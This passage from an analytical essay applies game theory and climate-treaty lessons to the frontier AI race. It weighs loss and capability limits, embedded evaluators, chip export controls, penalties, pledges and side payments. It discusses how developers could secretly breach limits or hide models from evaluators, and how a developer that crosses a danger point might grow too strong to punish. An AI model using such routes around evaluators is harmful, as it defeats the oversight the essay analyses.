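|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Some secrecy | A developer with something to hide | One company can start alone | Practices inside the company | It sets no limit |
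| Waiting period | Its newest model's help with research | Any developer, especially one whose model is good at research | American developers, by law | Which models researchers use, with evaluators inside | Only if the agency changes the wait |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Better pretrained models | A developer that secretly trains past it | Every frontier developer | Loss on shared test data, if auditors can rule out tricks | Yes, at an agreed milestone |
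| Limit that includes capability after training | Better finished models | A developer that hides its best model | Every frontier developer | Scores of unreleased models, with evaluators inside | It could, with similar milestones |
| Government power to block risky models | Models that it cannot show to be safe enough | A developer that overstates its safety | American developers, by law | Safety evidence, which experts may dispute | Yes, as better safeguards lower the risk |
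| International pacing | Depends on the agreement | A state or company with a secret project | At least the United States and China | Depends on the tools the open letter asked for | Depends on the agreement |

Only one of the proposals is useful if a company adopts it alone, and it sets no limit. The others all depend on mutual restraint, and an American law would not cover Chinese developers.

Pachocki's limit comes closest to the behaviour in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, where firms stay level with a safety threshold that rises over time. A milestone lets developers build more once they can monitor what they build. It also gives each developer a reason to fund monitoring research, provided all of them must wait for the same result. But if the milestone is vague, every developer has a reason to declare it reached.

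Larsen and colleagues point out that companies obeying a limit on loss can keep discovering better training methods without using them. Lorica (2026) attributes the same concern to Anthropic in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A developer that broke the limit after a year could apply a year's discoveries at once. In the running example at a 20% risk, restraint stops being the best reply to restraint when the prize exceeds 22.5. If stored methods raised the prize from 10 by 1 a month, that would happen after about a year.

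But the developers that obeyed would have stored methods too. If they noticed the breach and could catch up in three months, the lead would be worth little, and crossing the limit would be worthwhile only if the risk were low. Stored methods would therefore mostly help a developer whose breach others were slow to notice, which makes inside evaluators more important the longer a limit lasts. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would delay dangerous systems and could lead to a broader standard. They would prefer to restrict the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would leave fewer discoveries to store.

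### What changed after the accident

The Hugging Face incident changed how developers acted. OpenAI stopped some training soon afterwards, Anthropic searched its own records, and Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for proposing to slow the whole field. This is evidence against Tan's claim that an accident short of catastrophe won't lead developers to cooperate, but it is weak because OpenAI had to repair its systems anyway.

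Anthropic proposed pacing, but its progress did not visibly slow in the first months of public support for the idea. Its best internal model scored 175.8 on the index in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, according to 机器之心. Work on these models probably began before Amodei called for slower progress, and the training delay came too late to affect them.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the best example of a developer slowing down alone. A company that cared only about winning the race would not wait that long for nothing. But Anthropic also benefited, because it was improving the security of its weights, which a thief could use to erase its lead. It already had a model much stronger than anything it sold, so starting the next one later probably did little harm to its position. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, saw a further sacrifice in Anthropic's decision to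 move a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That might slow a company more than a late training run, because it delays discoveries as well as their use.

The delay was also too short to prove that Anthropic is cautious. In the running example, an optimistic developer gains 9.5 by convincing a cautious rival that it will hold back. If each month of lead is worth 1, the developer would lose only about 1.4 from a six-week delay. An optimist would readily accept that loss, and only a delay of more than nine months would deter it.

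Public agreement led to matching action on disclosure. OpenAI published its loss figures on November 22, Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic to do the same on November 30, and Kaplan did so "in kind" four days later. Commitments on evaluators spread in a similar way. Anthropic made one in September, and OpenAI had made one too by December, according to 机器之心. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a page from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, includes an announcement of a pilot towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI.

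The pauses did not spread in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic each attributed their pause to their own incidents or standards, not to a rival's pause. Disclosure may even have added some pressure to race. Within two weeks, both companies revealed unreleased models well ahead of their public ones. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, rivals that discover they are close take less care, at least when a small lead can decide the race.

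### What would count against each model

A prisoner's dilemma fits the record so far, because the developers' sacrifices were small or also benefited them. It would fit much less well if every leading developer kept to a voluntary limit for a year while any of them could have broken it unnoticed. One company's pause of a few weeks is too small a sacrifice to be much evidence against it.

In the coordination game, by contrast, cautious developers race only because they don't trust each other, so they should slow down once evaluators can confirm that the others have. If evaluators confirmed that all five leading developers had stopped at a common limit, and one then crossed it to get ahead, that would count against the coordination game, or at least show that this developer thought the risk was low or the prize very large. Nobody had run this test by early December, because the companies had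 not yet agreed on a limit.

Fudenberg and Koh's models predict that firms will eventually pace themselves as the danger grows, provided they can see each other stop. The spread of public support for pacing in 2026 is consistent with this prediction. Continued racing would count against the models if the developers agreed that the danger was high and could quickly see one another slow down. At present, continued racing could also mean that developers can't see each other well enough, or that they still think the danger is small compared with the prize.

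The best test of Tan's model would be a developer that held back for a long time after an accident while still expecting its rivals to cross the danger point. OpenAI's pauses come closest, since it stopped without a promise from anyone else. But it had no reason to think that a rival would do so during the week or two it was stopped.

Cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker, explains Altman's hope for common limits as well as any of these models does. A leader that favours regulation might also be trying to bind its rivals, and a company behind the leader might want a limit that stops the leader first. These motives become less plausible as the company supporting a limit gives up more. Based on Anthropic's index, a capability limit might restrict the company's own unreleased model almost at once, so accepting a limit would be much better evidence of sincerity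 than proposing one.

A laboratory experiment could separate some of these explanations more easily than observing the AI industry can. Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment had a winner and the Magdeburg experiment had a shared loss, but neither had both. A combined experiment could keep Magdeburg's ten players, known danger point of 150 chips and €15 loss, and add a prize for whoever kept the most chips if the group fell short.

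With a prize of €5, a player who gave nothing while the others gave fifteen would end with €7.75, less than the €12.50 they would keep by also giving fifteen. With a prize of €15, the same player would end with €17.75. Theory therefore predicts that groups could still cooperate at €5 but not at €15. If most groups succeeded at both, people would be more willing to hold back than the rebuilt game assumes. If they failed even at €5, having a winner at all would matter more than the size of the prize. Students playing for €15 would still differ from companies playing for control of an industry, but the result would show whether a prize can undo the effect of a known danger point.

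### Whether one country can slow down enough

The AI Futures Project's main criticism of Amodei's plan is that an American slowdown alone would probably not allow enough time for safety work. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Because he says little about international coordination, Lifland reads him as implying that an American slowdown could achieve most of this. Lifland expects safety work to take far longer than the American lead over China, in which case only an international agreement can provide enough time.

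Some of Amodei's own figures support this. In September he wanted an extra year or two, and in November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A two-year American slowdown would use up that lead unless China slowed down too. Tighter export controls might lengthen the lead, as Anthropic hopes. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer good methods to steal.

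Even a year-long pause might not bring the risk close to "very small". In simulations from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the chance of catastrophe was still 29% after the leader paused for twelve months.

Amodei replies that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed this. But he supports talks with China, and welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

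Whether a pause is feasible depends on how China would respond, which neither side knows. If China is certain to go ahead, the United States does better by racing in the running example, so Amodei is right to reject a pause by the United States alone. If China would join a pause that it could verify, both countries would do better by holding back. Lifland's plan is to pause first and negotiate, which would show how China responds but give up some of the United States' lead.

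Whether a pause is desirable depends on what people would lose by waiting. The running example gives joint restraint a payoff of 0, which leaves out the diseases that AI might have cured in the meantime. At a 20% risk, waiting together would still be better than crossing alone unless those losses exceeded 10. At a 5% risk, developers would want to cross even if they lost nothing by waiting. Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree partly about China and partly about how quickly careful work can reduce the risk.

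## Decide which climate remedies carry over

Trade restrictions, technical standards and side payments can support restraint in AI only if they make crossing the danger point worse for a developer than holding back. Penalties must also take effect before anyone crosses. Pledges can't change which option is better for a developer, so they help only those that would already hold back if they trusted their rivals.

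### What a penalty must be worth

In the running example at *p* = 5%, a developer that crosses alone expects to gain 5, compared with 0 if both developers hold back. A penalty of more than 5 on a lone crosser, or a reward of more than 5 for holding back, would therefore make holding back a developer's best response when the other holds back. This would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

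A penalty only slightly above 5 leaves restraint fragile, because each developer still has to trust the other to hold back. How much trust they need depends on whether anyone would punish them if both crossed.

| Penalty | How sure a developer must be of its rival if every crosser pays | How sure it must be if only a lone crosser pays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No level is enough | No level is enough |
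| 6 | 78% | 90% |
| 8 | 33% | 76% |
| 10 | It holds back whatever its rival does | 66% |

The last column applies if only the two developers can enforce the penalty, since a developer that has crossed is unlikely to punish its rival for crossing too. A reward for each developer that holds back works like the middle column, and a reward that both lose as soon as either crosses works like the last.

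The required penalty grows proportionally faster than the prize. Doubling *W* from 10 to 20 would raise the value of crossing alone to 14.5, and so nearly triple the penalty needed.

### Pledges and communication

Non-binding pledges worked in Magdeburg only when the students knew the danger point. Barrett and Dannenberg found from a questionnaire that students trusted each other more in that case, because they could see that the others had a strong incentive to be trustworthy.

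A pledge changes what players know about each other's intentions but not their payoffs. In the running example, a believable promise can therefore be enough to stop a developer from crossing at a 20% risk, but at 5%, a developer would cross even if it fully believed its rival's promise.

The closest AI counterparts to climate pledges are the companies' voluntary safety policies and the White House accord of September 2026. Developers have so far matched each other's disclosures but not pauses, so there is little evidence that pledges would hold back a developer that expected to gain by crossing the threshold.

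A conditional pledge protects whoever makes it but may not persuade others to join. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes two such pledges by Europe. In 1992, the European Community proposed a carbon tax on condition that other rich countries adopted one too. They refused, and it dropped the tax. At the Kyoto climate talks, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did the same, and eventually settled for 8%. Anthropic's conditional promises to wait could fail in the same way if its rivals don't want to wait.

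A penalty doesn't help if the offender has to impose it on itself. Under the Kyoto Protocol's rules, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country could refuse to accept a limit for that period unless it was generous enough to cancel the penalty. A company that writes its own safety policy can likewise change the policy when following it becomes expensive.

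### Trade restrictions and chips

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It bans trade in CFCs, and in products that contain them, between members and non-members. According to Barrett, members never had to enforce this ban, because the threat was enough to bring other countries in. The threat was credible because members had their own reasons to carry it out, since CFC production could otherwise have moved to non-members.

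Access to chips is the nearest AI counterpart. In November 2026, the US government issued a rule that restricts sales to certain foreign data centres and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule also covers renting. Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

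The rule has already changed what companies do. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out (as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The firm thinks Chinese developers may respond by training their models at home and running them abroad. That would change where they train, and perhaps how fast, but it isn't evidence that they will stop before any danger point.

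The controls also differ from Montreal's ban because a country could avoid the ban by joining the treaty, whereas no Chinese developer can escape the controls by holding back. If chip controls lower a developer's payoff by 6 whether or not it crosses, crossing alone still leaves it 5 better off than holding back. To work like Montreal's ban, the controls would have to ease for developers that accepted a limit and let others verify that they kept to it.

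Unconditional controls might even make the leader less cautious. Suppose each month of lead is worth 1 and controls lengthen an American developer's lead from ten months to twenty. The prize then doubles, and the risk needed to deter the developer from crossing alone rises from 10% to 18%.

Credibility is another problem, because the United States earned money from each sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China that it allowed, whereas Montreal's members benefited from enforcing their ban. The US government let Nvidia sell the chips in return for a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve the sales faster. Nvidia said in November that it would stop selling the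 chips in China.

Chip controls can also weaken over time. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers' share reached 41%. The controls probably contributed to this shift, though China had its own reasons to want a domestic industry. As Chinese chips improve, the threat to withhold American ones gives less leverage.

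### A winner that can ignore the penalty

Tariffs and fines usually come after a country has broken the rules. That worked for the ozone layer because a country that kept making CFCs might gain some sales, but no power over other countries. An AI developer that crosses the threshold and keeps control of its system might become strong enough to ignore a penalty or force others to withdraw it.

Suppose the winner has an even chance of becoming that strong, and nobody can collect a penalty after a catastrophe. At a 5% risk, the penalty takes effect only 47.5% of the time, so it has to be about 10.5 instead of 5. If the winner could ignore it nine times out of ten, it would have to be about 53. A larger prize therefore weakens a penalty by giving a developer more reason to cross, and may weaken it further by making the winner harder to punish.

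Repeated interaction doesn't solve this because the arrival of AGI ends the game, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Countries have to punish a breach before AGI arrives.

A penalty that takes effect before a developer crosses the danger point has to apply to preparations, such as buying chips or starting a large training run. Withholding chips and the deposit that Tan proposes both do this. Other countries can also still resist a developer at this stage. But they need to agree on a limit short of the danger point and detect a breach while the developer still needs something they can withhold. They may be unable to penalise a developer that already has enough chips in its data centre.

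### Standards that spread

Oil tankers used to pollute the sea mainly by flushing out ballast water mixed with oil. MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, requires them to keep oil and ballast water apart. Ports can turn away tankers that don't meet this standard, so shipowners have more reason to meet it as more ports require it. *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) calls this a "tipping game", in which everyone wants to join once enough others have.

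The standard was expensive and left less room for cargo, but inspectors could easily check it. Limits on how much oil a ship discharged would have been cheaper to meet but were hard to monitor. Negotiators nevertheless spent more than fifty years trying to make such limits work.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this kind of choice with groups of five students, who voted on which of two games to play. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player would get 10 if all contributed and 5 if none did, but could always gain by not contributing. In a tipping game, full cooperation paid only 8, but contributing was worthwhile once three others did. Every group that chose the tipping game reached full cooperation, but only half the groups ever chose it, though they could vote four times. The rest stayed with the prisoner's dilemma, which paid them less in practice.

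For AI, data centres are the obvious equivalent of ports. If their owners refused to host large training runs without outside inspectors, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all their computing power, would have to admit inspectors or build their own data centres. This could stop a developer before it crossed the threshold. But Google and Meta both own data centres and develop frontier models, so they would be enforcing the rule on themselves.

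An AI standard that applies only to products on sale would come too late, because a developer can use a dangerous system internally without selling it. MARPOL's tanker standards don't have this problem, since a tanker is useless without ports. An AI standard also has to cover every developer able to cross the danger threshold, whereas MARPOL can work without every tanker complying because one ship's oil doesn't pollute every sea.

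There is little evidence that AI safety standards spread in this way. Within about three months of Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise, which could be an early sign of tipping. But OpenAI may have done so because of public pressure, or because the promise required little of it, rather than because Anthropic's promise made its own more valuable.

The experiment is still a reason not to wait for a perfect measure of capability. A cruder limit that inspectors can check might hold when a better one would not. However, a limit on computing power could miss a dangerous system trained efficiently, whereas separating oil from ballast water did stop the pollution.

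### Climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015) proposed in *Climate Clubs* that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a ton, and charge a small tariff on all imports from countries that don't join. In his model, a 2% tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside the club. The tariff would benefit the members that imposed it, so they would have no reason to waive it. A ban on chip exports lacks this advantage because the seller loses business too.

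Nordhaus found that a relatively low tariff could bring most countries into a climate club if the target price was at most about $50 a ton. Small penalties therefore work when the obligations are modest. The stakes in AI may be much larger. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year worldwide. Even if crossing first brought a country only 1% of that, it would gain at least $170 billion a year, far more than the tariff would cost it.

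A club's influence also depends on who is outside it. A club without the United States could do little to restrain the leading developers except limit their access to foreign customers. A club led by the United States could offer chips and markets to countries that accepted a limit, but U.S. developers would have to accept the same limit.

Nordhaus assumed that countries would change international law to prohibit retaliation against the tariff. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) reply that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible. Chip restrictions could also provoke retaliation. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response to the November rule.

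Barrett and Dannenberg also tested two ways of linking trade to cooperation, again with groups of five students. In one version, a single player could impose the link on the whole group. When the gains from trade were small, all 20 groups tried this, but fewer than half cooperated. In the other version, the link took effect only if enough players signed up to make joining worthwhile for the rest. Three-quarters of the groups tried it, and those that did cooperated almost perfectly.

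The second design could be useful for AI. If an agreement took effect only once every developer able to cross had joined, signing would not commit a developer to holding back alone, which has an expected payoff of −14 at a 5% risk. Such a clause can't stop anyone from breaking the agreement afterwards, so at that risk the agreement would still need a penalty. The clause also delays all restraint until the last developer signs, whereas Lifland's plan would have the United States pause first.

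### Side payments

The Montreal Protocol also paid countries to cooperate. Rich countries covered developing countries' costs of giving up CFCs through a fund, to which they had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. For AI, the incentive might be money or a share in the medical and economic benefits of systems that stay below the danger point.

Suppose a cautious developer puts the risk at 20% and its optimistic rival puts it at 5%. The optimist expects to gain 5 by crossing alone, so it would hold back for a payment of 6. The cautious developer then ends with −6, compared with the −18 it expects if both cross. It could pay up to 10 before crossing alone became the better option. Both developers therefore gain from a payment between 5 and 10, even though they still disagree about the risk.

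But payments reward developers for seeming reckless. A cautious developer that would have held back without payment could pretend to be an optimist and demand 6. Milinski's extortioners did something similar. Montreal's fund limited this problem by tying payments to the costs of compliance, but a developer that holds back mainly gives up the prize, and nobody can audit that loss.

Nordhaus warns that payments can also break up a coalition. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the split, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Two AI developers could not safely do this to a third, because it could respond by crossing, so all three have to agree to any split. But any of the three could also threaten to cross unless it gets more than its share.

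Regular payments that stop when a developer breaks the limit would be safer than a lump sum, which nobody can recover after a breach. Paying in chips or advanced models could help the recipient cross the limit later. In the H200 arrangement, the United States was willing to exchange chip access for a tariff, but it did not ask for restraint.

### Finding the danger point

Knowing the danger point more precisely was enough to restore cooperation in the Magdeburg games because no player gained by crossing it, but such knowledge helps less when players can gain by crossing.

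In the earlier example of twenty small steps, each worth 1, developers took every step and ran a total risk of about 9.5%. Suppose research shows that all of this risk lies in the twentieth step. If that step is still worth only 1, each developer will skip it as long as its rival does, and the research will have prevented the danger entirely.

But if the twentieth step brings a prize of more than about 9.5, a developer will take that step even if its rival holds back, and even though both know it crosses into danger. The prize for a single step might be this large if it gave a lasting lead.

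Knowledge could still help in other ways, by giving an agreement a definite limit and inspectors something to check. Evidence that catastrophe was nearly certain beyond the limit would also deter developers, because they would be unlikely to survive to enjoy the prize. At a 95% risk, a developer crossing the limit alone would need a prize of more than 1,710 to expect a gain.

### A checklist

These questions can test any claim that climate research shows AI cooperation will succeed or fail.

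- Did anyone in the research gain by crossing? If not, the result applies to AI only where the prize is too small to outweigh the risk.
- Could the other players make up for one that refused? If they could, the research probably makes AI cooperation look too easy.
- What were the players unsure of? Not knowing where the danger point is has different effects from not knowing how bad crossing would be or what a rival is doing.
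- Would the parties keep their promises if they trusted each other? If not, more communication won't be enough.
- Does the remedy treat a developer that holds back better than one that crosses? A penalty that falls on both equally gives neither a reason to wait.
- Does the penalty take effect before anyone crosses, and do those who must impose it have a reason to do so?
- Can safety work move the danger point or lower the risk? If so, a result from a game with a fixed danger point may not last.
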